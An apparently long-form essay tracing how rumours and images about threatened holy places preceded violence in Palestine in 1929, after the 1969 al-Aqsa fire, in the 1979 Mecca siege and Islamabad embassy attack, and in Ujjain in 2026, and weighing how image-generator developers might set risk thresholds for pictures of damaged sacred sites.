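# False reports of desecration, communal violence, and how generative AI should treat images of sacred sites

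## What counts as a rumour-triggered attack, and what is a risk threshold?

Over the past century, false reports that somebody has attacked a holy place, or is about to, have come shortly before riots and lynchings in several countries. Most spread by word of mouth, newspaper, leaflet or phone message. Image generators can now produce a convincing picture of a mosque, temple or church in ruins from a typed sentence. The companies that build them therefore have to decide which of these pictures their systems should make, and on what terms.

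A small case from Jerusalem suggests that the decision involves more than spotting fakes. In April 2025 a group calling itself the Temple Mount Activists posted a short AI-made video. As JNS's *Qatar condemns 'plans' to destroy Al-Aqsa in response to AI video* describes it, the Dome of the Rock goes up in flames and the Jewish Temple appears in its place, while the Shema, a central Jewish prayer, plays. The caption reads "Next year in Jerusalem, messiah now". The Dome stands near al-Aqsa Mosque on the platform that Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif and Jews call the Temple Mount (Muslims often use "al-Aqsa" for the whole compound). On 19 April Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Qatar Strongly Condemns Reported Israeli Plans Targeting Al-Aqsa Mosque*, condemned "reports of plans" to destroy the mosque and put "the so-called Temple" there. (The ministry's web page prints the year as 2026,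 but newspapers quoted the statement in April 2025.)

Other parties read the same video differently. Jordan called it "extremist, racist incitement", according to The New Arab's *Arab countries condemn Israeli settlers for video depicting Al-Aqsa destruction* (2025). The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *UAE Strongly Condemns Extremist Calls to Destruct Al-Aqsa Mosque* (2025), accused settler organisations of calling for the destruction of both buildings. JNS described a vision of the Temple's "miraculous reestablishment". None of these governments said that the mosque had burned, and neither news outlet reported an attack in response. But Qatar's statement doesn't mention a video, so somebody who read only that statement would learn of a plot against the mosque without learning that the evidence for it was an animation.

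A "made with AI" label would have changed very little here, since everyone involved seems to have known the video was AI-generated. Should an AI system make such a video when a user asks for one? If it should sometimes refuse, how likely and how serious must the harm be before it does?

### The terms

The encyclopedia entry *Rumors* defines a rumour as unconfirmed information that people pass around while trying to make sense of an ambiguous or threatening situation. They may well believe it to be fact. It is a rumour because the evidence for it is weak, so it can turn out to be true, partly true or false.

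Events in Ujjain, a Hindu pilgrimage city in central India, show how partly true rumours arise. In September 2026 the authorities began removing part of a mosque, the Shahi Masjid, to widen a road before a Hindu festival in 2028. During the work a minaret collapsed and damaged another part of the building. *Ujjain Shahi Masjid Minar Removal* (Batta, 2026) describes this as an accident. The city's chief administrator asked residents to ignore communal rumours on social media. A resident who passed on the true news that the mosque was damaged could have added that the damage was deliberate, contradicting the official account with no easy way of checking it.

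"Communal" in that appeal is Indian usage. Communal violence means violence between religious or ethnic groups, or by a crowd against members of such a group. Desecration means damage or insult to a sacred site, text or object, as its community sees it. The community's view matters because believers may be offended by things that seem ordinary to an outsider, such as a road scheme or a visitor in the wrong clothes.

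A trigger is the event or report that immediately precedes an outbreak of violence. The term describes only timing, because it is much harder to establish whether the trigger caused the violence or only determined when it began after years of grievance. A flashpoint period is a stretch of days in which a dispute, a festival or a recent killing has made an outbreak more likely at a particular place.

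A rumour-triggered attack is communal violence triggered by a rumour that a desecration has happened or is planned. The April 2025 video doesn't qualify because it led to diplomatic protest rather than violence. Ujjain is a borderline case. *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive; 10 Booked, 2,500 Police Deployed* (Mehta, 2026) reports clashes that injured six policemen, and a police case against ten people, five of them social media influencers. Misleading posts were circulating, but the crowd could also see a real demolition crew, so calling the posts "the trigger" would discount the crew's role.

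### Four ways for a report to be false

The reports that precede such attacks go wrong in different ways, and each way calls for a different check.

- An invented event. Word goes round that strangers have burned the scriptures in a village shrine, and nobody has burned anything.
- A miscaptioned image. A genuine photograph of a mosque wrecked in one country's war circulates as this morning's news from another country.
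- A doctored or synthetic image. In Ujjain, police opened a case over misleading posts about the mosque, including AI-made pictures and videos that, according to a September 2026 report in the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran, played a part in the unrest.
- A real image or act whose purpose people misread. Viewers take an animation of a messianic hope as proof of an operational plan.

A visit to the shrine disproves a report of an invented event, at least for people who trust the visitor. A reverse image search will often find the original of a miscaptioned photograph. Detection tools and hidden watermarks can help identify a synthetic picture, though neither is perfect. Examining a picture can't settle a dispute over a misread purpose, because the dispute is about what somebody intends and the picture may be exactly what it appears to be.

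DW's *US envoy poses with doctored image of east Jerusalem* (2018) reported that the American ambassador to Israel, David Friedman, had posed with an aerial picture of Jerusalem in which a Jewish temple replaced al-Aqsa. The picture had obviously been edited, to anybody who knows the city, but the press photograph of Friedman holding it was genuine. The embassy had to correct the inference that the United States endorsed the scene, and it tried to do so by saying that someone had tricked him. Forensic analysis would not have helped. Palestinian Muslims drew a similar inference from Jewish pictures of the Dome of the Rock in the 1920s, long before image-editing software existed.

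The Temple Mount Activists had posted an earlier AI video of al-Aqsa in flames in September 2024, with the caption "Coming soon in these days", according to JNS. Hamas warned of "grave consequences" at the time, according to The New Arab's *Hamas warns of 'grave consequences' after extremist Jewish group publishes AI video* (2024). A Muslim viewer who concluded that this group would like the mosque gone surely did not misread the video. It was unsupported to conclude that the group also had a plan, with people, means and a date, but a caption like that makes this conclusion very easy to draw. Reports of this kind often contain something true, which is one reason a flat denial tends to persuade few people.

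### Why holy places are unusual things to fight over

A false report of damage to a holy place matters to many more people than one about a warehouse, which concerns mainly its owner and insurer. *What Is Sacred Space?*, a chapter of the political scientist Ron Hassner's 2009 book *War on Sacred Grounds*, helps explain why. Following the historian of religion Mircea Eliade, Hassner starts from what holy places do for believers. They can communicate with the divine there and expect a divine presence, and the place gives meaning to the world around it. Because people can also offend the divine at such a place, communities draw boundaries around it and police who enters and how they behave.

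Hassner concludes on his research page, *holy places*, that sacred sites, unlike other plots of land, are indivisible. The rock under the Dome in Jerusalem is a clear example. Many Jews identify it as the foundation stone of the world and the site of the Temple. Muslims believe that Muhammad prayed on it and ascended from it to heaven. Neither community would be satisfied with half of the rock or accept another rock or money in exchange. Writing about military operations at shrines, Hassner also notes that a sacred site can draw in a national, regional or even global community of believers, where an ordinary fight would have only local observers. People who have never seen Jerusalem feel an injury to al-Aqsa as an injury to themselves, and they are also the least able to check a report of damage in person.

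Hassner proposes two measures of how dangerous a sacred site is, centrality and vulnerability. Centrality is how well a site performs its religious functions compared with the religion's other sites. In one Muslim tradition, a prayer in Jerusalem counts for a thousand, in Medina for ten thousand, and in Mecca for a hundred thousand. The more central the site, the more likely its community is to act when someone challenges it. Vulnerability is how tightly the community restricts access and behaviour, which determines how readily believers will interpret an outsider's presence or conduct as an offence. St Peter's in Rome is highly central but admits tourists of every faith, so friction is fairly low. Mount Kailash in the Himalayas is sacred to four religions, but almost nobody reaches the summit, so there are few chances to cause offence.

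This scheme doesn't fit pictures well, because Hassner's measures concern people who physically go to a site, and a guard at the gate can stop them. Someone could forge a photograph of a wrecked shrine on Kailash without going there. The mountain's remoteness protects it from visitors, but it would also make the forgery harder to disprove.

Not everyone accepts the indivisibility claim. The anthropologist Glenn Bowman, in *Shared Shrines and the Discourse of Clashing Civilisations*, draws on 35 years of research on Christians and Muslims who used the same shrines around the eastern Mediterranean. He objects that Hassner treats religious communities as united, when their members often disagree about whether to share. He thinks people prepare the ground for outbreaks of violence by circulating stories and images of a dangerous neighbour until the danger seems obvious. Robert Hayden, whose rival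 account Bowman also criticises, holds that violence is likely only when one group's dominance over a place is contested. Richard Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, argues that people can divide sacred territory more easily than scholars assume, but he agrees with Hassner that sacred buildings and enclosures are generally indivisible. Sosis also cautions that most people who declare themselves ready for martyrdom over a holy land do not act on it, which applies directly to angry posts and communiqués.

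Hassner and Bowman disagree less than they first appear to. Hassner concedes that sharing happens at small folk shrines, "where it matters the least", and Bowman doesn't deny that shared sites can turn violent. For judging false reports, it is enough to know that believers cannot treat the loss of a major shrine as something to repair or replace, and that hundreds of millions of believers may care. If Bowman is right about how outbreaks build, the images already in circulation matter as well as the latest one.

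### How a sentence becomes a picture, and where a developer can intervene

Many image generators are diffusion models. Developers build them by adding random noise to a very large collection of captioned pictures and training a neural network to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, a program starts with pure noise and repeatedly uses the network to remove a little of it until an image remains. The user's prompt, converted into numbers, steers every step. Many systems compute each step both with and without the prompt and then exaggerate the difference, so that the picture matches the prompt more closely. Other generators build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text.

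A user can also begin with a photograph. The program adds noise to one region, such as a dome, then fills it in again using a new prompt such as "collapsed and burning". The street, the sky and the neighbouring houses stay as they were photographed. Video models apply the same idea to many frames together so that the smoke moves plausibly from one to the next. The program does not check any record of whether the dome has collapsed.

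Developers have three main controls, of which refusal is the bluntest. A filter screens the prompt before generation or the finished picture, and can block either one. But a prompt containing the words "mosque on fire" could come from a forger, a novelist commissioning a cover, or a teacher preparing a lesson on a real arson, and you often can't tell which from the prompt alone. A strict filter therefore also blocks legitimate requests that carry little risk, a problem known as over-refusal.

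A developer can instead alter the prompt. Many systems already use a language model to rewrite prompts, and the rewrite can drop the name of a real shrine or ask for a watercolour rather than a news photograph. This removes most of what made the picture useful to the forger, probably without any loss to the novelist.

Provenance marking adds evidence of how a picture was made without changing what it shows. The evidence can be a visible label, a hidden watermark in the pixels, or a signed record in the file. Cropping can remove a label, and a screenshot discards the signed record. All three controls also depend on the developer running the system. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it themselves can usually switch them off.

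These controls apply mainly to synthetic images, so they only partly address the four kinds of false report. People can invent an event without a picture, or miscaption a photograph without using AI. Marking content as artificial does little to stop people from misreading its purpose, as the openly artificial video of April 2025 showed, though refusing or altering the request could keep the misleading content from being made. Marginal risk, the harm an AI system adds beyond what people could do without it, also matters. For example, the picture that embarrassed the American ambassador in 2018 required only photo-editing software.

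### Risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes risk thresholds as limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept. For a developer or platform that handles images of sacred sites, the threshold is the level of expected harm, roughly probability multiplied by severity, at which it changes what it allows.

AI companies have mostly set their limits as capability thresholds instead, which concern what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Capability is easier to test than risk, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers commonly use it as a proxy. The proxy is close to useless for pictures of sacred sites, because widely available models can already produce a convincing image of a burning temple and so passed any sensible capability threshold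 some time ago. The risk of each request depends more on who is asking, which site they name and what is happening there that week.

Existing severity limits don't help much either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or injured, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. A riot that killed thirty people would fall far below that threshold. The same evaluation scored the framework zero on whether it states its tolerance for each risk as a numerical probability combined with a numerical severity, so there is no existing figure to scale down for smaller disasters.

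*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises starting with a limited number of defined scenarios and making each threshold specific enough that different evaluators with the same information would reach the same verdict. "Avoid inflammatory religious imagery" fails that test, since two reviewers could easily disagree about the 2025 video, as several governments and a news agency in effect did. A rule about photorealistic damage to a named, standing shrine during a flashpoint period comes closer. It would also let the answer depend on timing. A realistic picture of the Shahi Masjid in rubble was riskier to provide in the last week of September 2026, when police and protesters were clashing outside the building, than a year earlier.

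## What part did rumours and pictures play in the violence of 1929 in Palestine?

In the last week of August 1929, Arab crowds attacked Jews in Jerusalem, Hebron, Safed and many smaller places in Palestine. For most of the previous year, Muslim leaders had been warning that the Jews meant to take over the Haram al-Sharif / Temple Mount. Britain governed Palestine under a League of Nations mandate, and in 1917 its foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, had promised the Jews a national home there.

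After the riots, the British government sent a commission of inquiry under Sir Walter Shaw, a retired colonial chief justice. The country had been changing fast. The Shaw Commission's *Excerpts from Commission on the Palestine Disturbances of August 1929* (1930) reports that about 55,000 Jews lived there at the end of 1918, and that over the next ten years arrivals exceeded departures by 75,000. Witnesses spent a surprising amount of time arguing about pictures.

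### The screen at the Western Wall

The Western Wall, which Muslims call al-Buraq, is part of the outer wall of the Haram al-Sharif / Temple Mount, so a dispute about the pavement in front of it could easily become a dispute about the mosques inside. Jews pray there because the lowest stones probably date from Herod's Temple. Muslims hold that Muhammad tethered his steed, Buraq, there on his journey to heaven. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 February 1968 from the Permanent Representative of Jordan* (1968) reprints the report of an international commission that surveyed the site in 1930. The disputed stretch was about 30 metres long and the pavement about 4 metres wide.

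A Muslim charitable trust owned the pavement, and Jews had access by long custom. The British tried to keep everything as it had been under the Ottomans, a principle known as the status quo. In 1925 they forbade Jews to bring benches, even for the old and infirm. Under a rule like that, either side could treat new furniture as a claim to the site.

Jewish worshippers put up a screen at the Western Wall to separate men from women for the Day of Atonement, 24 September 1928. Muslims complained that the screen was an innovation, and a British officer ordered its removal the night before the holy day. Nobody complied, so police took it away on the day itself. Two weeks later the Supreme Muslim Council, headed by the Mufti of Jerusalem, Hajj Amin al-Husseini, wrote to the government that the Jews aimed to take possession of al-Aqsa "gradually", starting with the Wall.

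Jewish leaders repeatedly denied the story. The Va'ad Leumi, the elected council of Palestine's Jews, published an open letter to Muslims in November 1928, and the colonial secretary gave the House of Commons "an absolute assurance" the same month. The Shaw Commission concluded that the story nevertheless "continued and indeed gained strength."

Events at the Wall probably undid much of the effect of the denials. Muslim authorities cut a door that turned the pavement into a thoroughfare, and the historian Colin Shindler, in *A British Cover-Up?* (2004), describes noise and music organised to disturb the worshippers. A Jewish group, the Pro-Wailing Wall Committee, held mass meetings. *A Mechitza, the Mufti, and the Beginnings of the Arab-Israeli Conflict*, in the Jewish Review of Books, recounts that on 15 August 1929 a newspaper carried an interview in which the Ashkenazi chief rabbi, Abraham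 Isaac Kook, called for the evacuation of the Arab quarter beside the Wall. A family living in that quarter had good reason to think that some Jews wanted more than a place to pray. That is a long way from a plan to seize the mosque, but the denials didn't address residents' fear of being removed from the quarter.

### From the demonstrations to the killings

15 August 1929 was Tisha B'Av, the fast on which Jews mourn the destruction of the Temples. Harry Luke, the acting head of the British administration, allowed young Jews to march to the Wall on condition that they raised no flag and shouted no slogans, but they raised the flag. Shindler calls the protest otherwise quiet and orderly. *Al Buraq Uprising*, a Palestinian account from Jerusalem Story, says the marchers sang the Zionist anthem as a deliberate provocation. Muslims held a counter-demonstration the next day and burned Jewish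 prayer books and the notes that worshippers leave between the stones.

On 17 August a Jewish boy went to fetch his football from an Arab's tomato garden, and somebody stabbed him in the quarrel that followed. The fight left eleven Jews and fifteen Arabs wounded, and a Jewish crowd attacked nearby Arab houses. The boy died, and Jews and Arabs kept attacking each other all week.

On Friday 23 August villagers came to Jerusalem for midday prayers, many of them carrying sticks and clubs. According to the Shaw Commission, excited crowds were leaving the Haram by 12.30 and were ferociously attacking Jews by 1.15.

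At about nine the next morning, Arabs in Hebron attacked the Jewish quarter and outlying Jewish houses. The town had one British police officer. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hebron Massacre*, Hebron's Jewish leaders had turned down protection from the Haganah, a Zionist defence force, because they trusted the local Arab leadership. The attackers killed 67 people. Arab friends and neighbours saved some Jews by hiding them. On 29 August, a mob in Safed killed or wounded about 45 Jews.

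The Shaw Commission counted 133 Jews and 87 Arabs killed in all. The encyclopedia entry *Hebron Massacre* gives 116 Arab dead, and another entry, *Shaw Commission*, implies the same figure by giving a total of 249 deaths. The gap may come from how the Commission counted, since its figure for wounded Arabs includes only those treated in hospitals.

The historian Hillel Cohen, quoted in the Jewish Review of Books, writes that Arabs murdered most of the Jewish victims, who were unarmed, in their own homes. Most of the Arab dead were taking part in attacks, and British forces shot most of them. Cohen thinks that about twenty Arabs who took no part in any attack died in Jewish lynchings and revenge killings or from indiscriminate British fire. The worst Jewish attack that the Commission recorded, between Jaffa and Tel Aviv, killed the imam of a mosque and some six other people.

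Real desecrations also took place that week. Arab rioters wrecked synagogues in Hebron. On 26 August Jews badly damaged a mosque in a Jerusalem neighbourhood and desecrated the tombs inside. Both attacks came after the violence had begun, and neither was at the site people had been warned about for a year.

### What the pictures showed, and who passed them on

Jewish schools and charities in Jerusalem had long sent decorated prints and textiles to their supporters. Many of the prints were mizrachs, which Jewish families hang on an east wall to mark the direction of prayer. They often showed the Dome of the Rock, since it stands where Jews believe the Temple stood and is easy to recognise. Some added Jewish symbols or a flag.

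These prints became evidence in 1929. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA), a news agency plainly on the Jewish side, covered the hearings in detail. Its article *Inquiry Commission to Examine Grand Mufti Monday in Own Home* reports that Hajj Tawfiq Hammad, a former mayor of Nablus, testified that the Zionists had designs on the Muslim holy places. Asked how he knew, he cited "many pictures with the Zionist flag over the dome rock" and explained that hoisting an emblem over a place announces possession of it.

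Arab counsel then produced a cartoon from a New York Yiddish paper, *Dos Yiddishe Folk*, that showed a Jewish flag on a domed building. It was titled "A Dream Realized" and dated 30 April 1920, just after the Allied powers assigned Palestine to Britain at the San Remo conference. Somebody in Nablus might understandably have taken it as a statement of policy.

An earlier witness, a translator for the Arab Executive (the main Palestinian Arab political body), had told the Commission that the prints were pre-war souvenirs from a religious school in Jerusalem, and that a Muslim delegation had taken them to the Hejaz, the region around Mecca, in 1925 to win support against Zionism. The year is doubtful, because the witness said the delegation hoped to win over King Hussein of the Hejaz, who had abdicated in 1924. According to the caption of a photograph, *Sheikh Al Muzaffar addressing the crowd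 in Mecca*, the delegation's leader, Abd al-Qadir al-Muzaffar, told pilgrims in 1920 about Zionist plans for the holy sites. On either date, the pictures reached Mecca years before the quarrel over the screen.

The Library of Congress' *The dangerous picture that the Zionists put out* describes one such surviving print, which shows the Dome of the Rock, Rachel's Tomb and Bethlehem, with text in Hebrew and Arabic. In the Arabic title, the campaigners call it the dangerous picture that Zionist Jews are circulating. They also record their own part in spreading it, crediting al-Muzaffar with showing it to the pilgrims and distributing it to the Muslim world.

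Jewish counsel claimed at the hearings that hardly any Arab would have seen the pictures if the Mufti had not bought up every copy he could find in Jewish shops. The detail about the shops came from an advocate arguing a case and may not be true. But the surviving print supports the general point that Arab campaigners showed these images to Muslims who would never otherwise have seen them.

There is no sign that anybody altered the images that witnesses and counsel discussed in 1929. The mizrachs and the cartoon were Jewish work and looked much as their makers had intended. Some prints set a photograph of the Dome inside a decorated border, which makes them composites, but nobody offered them as a record of an event. The campaigners changed the captions and showed the pictures to a different audience. In the terms set out earlier, these are real images whose purpose people misread, much like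 the animation of April 2025.

Accounts of doctored photographs came later. The best known is in *Days of Our Years*, a 1939 memoir by the journalist Pierre van Paassen. He wrote that Arabs leaving prayers in Hebron on the eve of the massacre received falsified photographs of the Jerusalem mosque in ruins, with a caption blaming Zionist bombs. If this happened, those photographs would be the closest thing in 1929 to a synthetic image of a destroyed shrine.

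There are reasons to doubt van Paassen's story. A forged photograph handed out the night before a massacre would have been Jewish counsel's best exhibit, yet the pictures that dominate JTA's coverage of the hearings are mizrachs and cartoons introduced by the Arab side. No such photograph appears in the Commission's list of causes either. Without a surviving copy or testimony from the time, the story is too weak to rely on.

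A better-documented case of a false picture comes from 1931, two years after the riots. JTA's *Accusation That Jews Have Designs on Mosque of Omar Area Made Again* describes leaflets that circulated at a Muslim congress in Jerusalem. One carried a photograph of Jews gathered round what the caption called a machine gun, supplied by the British for use against the Arabs. JTA identified it as a drill in the Athlit quarry, which makes the photograph a miscaptioned image in the strict sense. The quarry supplied stone for the new harbour at Haifa, and the British government's annual report for 1929, *Mandate for Palestine*, records that the works employed 517 Arabs and 80 Jews at the end of that year. Delegates at the congress also received a pamphlet that reproduced the mizrachs again.

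The pictures' effect on behaviour is harder to establish. No witness in these accounts reported a rioter mentioning one. The prints also dated from before the First World War, and the Shaw Commission found no recorded Arab attack of this kind on Jews in the eighty years before 1920, but three in the decade that followed. The same picture of the Dome had presumably looked like pious decoration under Ottoman rule, but after the Balfour Declaration a Muslim could connect it to a real government policy on Jewish settlement.

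In his testimony, Kook, the chief rabbi, tried to separate the hope for a Temple from any plan to bring it about. JTA's *Rabbi Kook in Open Court Disposes of Mosque Area Myth* reports him saying that observant Jews may not set foot in the Temple area because of its holiness, and that redemption would come through the Messiah, when the Temple would be a house of prayer for all nations. JTA thought this settled the matter, but a Muslim listener might have noticed that Kook still expected a Temple.

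The people spreading the accusation may have believed it. The Mufti gave evidence without the press present, so JTA's *Mufti Declaring Jews Have No Rights of Access to Wailing Wall* is second-hand at best. According to that report, he cited the mizrachs as evidence that Jews had designs on the mosque, along with a speech in which Lord Melchett, a British Zionist, spoke of devoting his life to rebuilding the Temple. The Mufti refused to accept that Melchett had spoken figuratively, and also said he believed in the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery. The Shaw Commission concluded that whether the Muslim leaders believed everything they circulated "must remain a matter of conjecture".

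### What people heard in the last days

The general accusation about the mosque had circulated for most of a year. In August people began to pass on more specific reports, many about fighting rather than holy places.

Agitators toured the countryside in the third week of August. On 22 August the headmen of Kabalan, a village near Nablus, received a letter saying that Jews and Muslims would fight in Jerusalem on Friday the 23rd and calling on all Muslims to come and help. It bore the Mufti's signature, which both sides agreed was forged. Jerusalem's Jewish vice-mayor later testified that on the same day an Arab woman selling vegetables warned his wife of a massacre, telling her, "Tomorrow is our day." He passed the warning on to the authorities. Both Arabs and Jews had therefore heard that something would happen on the 23rd. A prediction of violence can help cause it if it brings thousands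 of anxious men with clubs to the same place.

On the Friday, a report spread that Jews had murdered two Arabs. The Mufti's evidence, as relayed by JTA, may show how it began. He said he tried and failed to calm the crowd in the Haram after shots were fired at about noon. Communist leaflets in Arabic and Hebrew then appeared, and two bleeding Arabs came to the Damascus Gate, a short walk away. The crowd began to shout that the Jews were killing "our brethren". As the story spread across the Old City, the two wounded men could easily have been reported as dead.

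The Shaw Commission found that the outbreak was "from the beginning an attack by Arabs on Jews" and that nobody had established any earlier murders by Jews that might excuse it. Many in the crowd had brought clubs, and a police officer testified to having questioned the Mufti about them at eleven that morning, before anybody had fired a shot. The report of the two murders may therefore explain when the crowd turned on passers-by, but not why so many had come armed. The belief that the mosque was in danger, together with the week of stabbings and beatings, is a more likely explanation for that. By the definition used here, the outbreak was a rumour-triggered attack only in a loose sense, because the last report before it was about murders and the reports about the mosque were older.

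It is less clear how the news reached Hebron. According to JTA's *Report of Palestine Inquiry Commission, Made Public, Places Entire Blame* (1930), the Commission found that the disturbances spread outwards from Jerusalem over several days. That fits a story carried by travellers, but it would equally fit a story about the riot itself, which was true by Friday evening.

One late rumour was partly true, and the authorities acted on it. On 27 August the Mufti telephoned Luke to say that a crowd in the Haram was demanding weapons because the government had broken its promise not to arm the Jews. Four days earlier the police had issued guns to 18 Jewish ex-soldiers and staves to about 60 other Jews to defend Jewish districts. Luke could not truthfully deny the rumour, and he disarmed and disbanded the Jewish special constables. The Commission acknowledged that this was a great affront to Jews.

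### The Commission's causes and Snell's reservations

The Shaw Commission (1930) distinguished the fundamental cause of the violence from its immediate causes. It found that the fundamental cause was Arab hostility to the Jews, arising from disappointed national hopes and fear for the economic future. Arabs feared that Jewish immigration and land purchases would cost them their livelihoods and eventually put them under Jewish rule. The Commission thought that without this hostility there would have been no disturbances, or "little more than a local riot".

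It then listed six immediate causes:

- the chain of incidents at the Wall from September 1928 to 16 August 1929
- inflammatory articles in some Arabic papers, one Hebrew daily and an English-language Jewish weekly
- propaganda among less-educated Arabs
- the enlargement of the Jewish Agency, which brought non-Zionist Jews into the work of building the national home
- too few troops and reliable police
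- a belief that political considerations could sway the Palestine government

The Commission explicitly ranked causes only within the first item. It put the Jewish demonstration of 15 August first, the activities of the Society for the Protection of the Moslem Holy Places second, and the Pro-Wailing Wall Committee some way behind. The Society had campaigned on the claim that Jews had designs on the mosque, so the Commission gave that accusation a substantial role, though it ranked it below an actual march and flag. It didn't list the pictures separately.

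The majority held that the campaign about the Wall aimed partly to annoy the Jews and partly to rally Muslim opinion, and that the Mufti must accept "a share in the responsibility" for what followed. But they acquitted him of inciting the riots, arguing in part that his influence was weak and a rival party's was strong in three of the four towns outside Jerusalem with the worst violence.

Henry Snell, a Labour member of the Commission, disagreed in a separate note. JTA's *Snell Attributes Greater Responsibility to Mufti and Arab Executive Leaders* quotes Snell as "not satisfied that he [the Mufti] is directly responsible". Snell charged that the Mufti knew what kind of campaign it was, understood the danger of spreading exciting religious propaganda, and failed to control it, which is closer to recklessness than to conspiracy. COJS, an online archive of Jewish history, overstates Snell's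 disagreement when it says he blamed the Mufti for planning the riots in advance. Snell also thought the Arabs' economic and political fears were exaggerated, and that Palestine mainly needed "a change of mind" on their part.

There are reasons to read the majority's findings with some care. According to COJS, the colonial secretary wanted the Commission to avoid blaming the Mufti directly, because a trial could have turned Muslims as far away as India against Britain. The League's Permanent Mandates Commission, which supervised British rule, rejected the conclusion that nobody had planned the outbreak. JTA's *British Reply Protests Strictures of Mandates Commission on Palestine Policy* reports that Britain protested.

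In 2003 the British National Archives released testimony that the Shaw Commission had heard in private. Shindler reported in 2004 that somebody had edited the police reports from Hebron and Safed. The edits removed criticism of Arab attitudes, the names of people involved in the violence, comments that the Jews had been vulnerable and unaggressive, and references to the failure to provide enough police. Luke also admitted that he lacked the forces to impose a ruling in the Jews' favour at the Wall. Shindler's account does not cover pictures or rumours, but it suggests that the published report understated the shortage of police. That shortage matters here because a crowd that has heard a false report can do far more damage in a town with one British officer.

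### How historians differ

Bernard Wasserstein, quoted in the Jewish Review of Books, calls the Mufti's "year-long campaign" about the threat to the holy places the key to what happened in 1929. On this view, the quarrel over the screen might not have led to violence without that campaign.

Hillel Cohen, in *Year Zero of the Arab-Israeli Conflict 1929*, treats the riots as the real start of the national conflict. Cohen thinks Arabs had come to see that Jews of every kind regarded the country as theirs. In his view, the attackers therefore believed they were killing enemies bent on conquest rather than neighbours. This would explain why the killers in Hebron did not spare ultra-Orthodox Jews, which the dispute over the Wall doesn't explain well. Avraham Sela, in a 1994 article in *The Muslim World*, also calls 1929 a watershed, and describes the riots as unprecedented in the conflict for their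 length, geographical reach and damage to life and property.

The reviewer for the Jewish Review of Books is unpersuaded by Cohen and complains that the book hardly quotes the Mufti's speeches, which leaves out much of the evidence for the rival explanation. That criticism seems fair, but it doesn't show that Cohen is wrong about why people found the speeches believable. The two accounts are largely compatible. An Arab who already feared losing the country had a reason to believe the story about the mosque, and the story connected that fear to a specific place and date.

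The violence is hard to attribute entirely to the Mufti's campaign, because it was worst in several towns where his party was weak. Yet a survivor from Safed, who was five at the time, remembered at eighty that the crowd there had chanted that Hajj Amin was the sword of the faith. Such an old memory from early childhood is weak evidence, but it fits with the letter to Kabalan, whose author forged the Mufti's signature and presumably expected villagers to act on it. By late August, people outside the Mufti's control were using both his name and the story about the mosque.

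## What have later reports about holy places in Jerusalem and Mecca led to?

The mosque at the centre of the 1929 rumours was undamaged at the time, but it did burn forty years later. The other later reports from Jerusalem and Mecca also had a real basis, such as an armed seizure, a group with a cornerstone or a newly opened tunnel exit. The errors were mostly about who was responsible or what would happen next. That makes a correction harder to write, because "nothing has happened" would be false.

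### The al-Aqsa fire, 1969

Israel captured the Haram al-Sharif / Temple Mount from Jordan in the June 1967 war. On 21 August 1969 Denis Michael Rohan, an Australian visitor, set a fire that destroyed the twelfth-century pulpit of al-Aqsa Mosque. Rohan, a Christian, believed God had chosen him to clear the site for a new Temple.

Israeli police arrested him two days later. By then many Muslims had wrongly concluded that Israel was behind the fire. Israelis had at first suspected, also wrongly, an accident during renovation work or a plot by the Palestinian group Fatah to make Israel look guilty. Each guess suited the people who made it.

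A court tried Rohan and found him insane, and Israel deported him in 1974 after he had spent several years in a mental institution. The trial left little doubt about who set the fire, but people who suspected Israel had little reason to accept an Israeli court's account of his motives. Some later accounts still describe Rohan as a Jew.

The false complaint was mixed with a more reasonable one, that the mosque had burned while Israel controlled the city. The research organisation Crisis Group reports in *How to Preserve the Fragile Calm at Jerusalem's Holy Esplanade* (2016) that Jordanian officials still cited the fire decades later when they asked Israel to allow the compound its own firefighting equipment. By late 2015 the compound had a car with a dozen extinguishers, a ladder and a long hose.

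### Mecca and Islamabad, 1979

On 20 November 1979, several hundred armed Sunni extremists seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca, the holiest site in Islam. Their leader, a Saudi named Juhayman al-Otaybi, presented one of his companions as the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect before the end of the world. Their demands included an end to oil exports to the United States. Saudi forces took two weeks to recapture the building.

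Little reliable news came out at first. Random House's *Declassified Documents*, a list of American diplomatic cables about the siege, includes one from the first day reporting that telephone links had been cut and one from the second relaying conflicting accounts of the uprising.

Followers of Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of Iran's revolution, had been holding American embassy staff hostage in Tehran since 4 November. According to Shlachter (1979), in *U.S. Embassy in Pakistan Attacked*, Khomeini said it was "not far-fetched to assume" that American imperialism and international Zionism had attacked the mosque. He worded the accusation as a guess, but Pakistani newspapers reported it as news, according to Brookings' *1979*.

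Foreign radio probably made things worse. Thornton (1979), in *Memorandum From Thomas Thornton of the National Security Council Staff*, reviewed the coverage for the White House. The BBC had run its item on Mecca next to one about American reinforcements in the Indian Ocean, and he thought "fevered minds" could have drawn the wrong conclusion. Voice of America, the US government's station, carried an item that wrongly blamed Shias and was badly received by Shias in Pakistan.

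Barrington King was second-in-command at the embassy, which burned after a false report about who had seized the mosque in Mecca. In an oral history published by ADST, an American diplomatic history association, he said he had "never quite got the story straight" about where the accusation came from. In the same interviews, which began in 1990, more than a decade after the fire, he wrongly described the gunmen as Shiites.

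At about noon on 21 November, students from a university in Islamabad, Pakistan, led an attack on the US embassy there. Brookings links them to the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami. Witnesses told Shlachter that more than 2,000 people took part, while King guessed that the crowd reached 10,000 or 15,000 at its height. The 24 armed police on the compound couldn't hold the crowd back.

About 137 people, most of them Pakistani staff, locked themselves in a steel-lined vault on the top floor. Rioters set fire to the building below them and fired into the air vents. After about five hours, the carpet was smouldering and the crowd was thinning. A party from the vault reached the roof by another route and cleared it, and the rest climbed out through a hatch as Pakistani troops arrived. ADST counts six dead: two American servicemen, two Pakistani employees and two student protesters.

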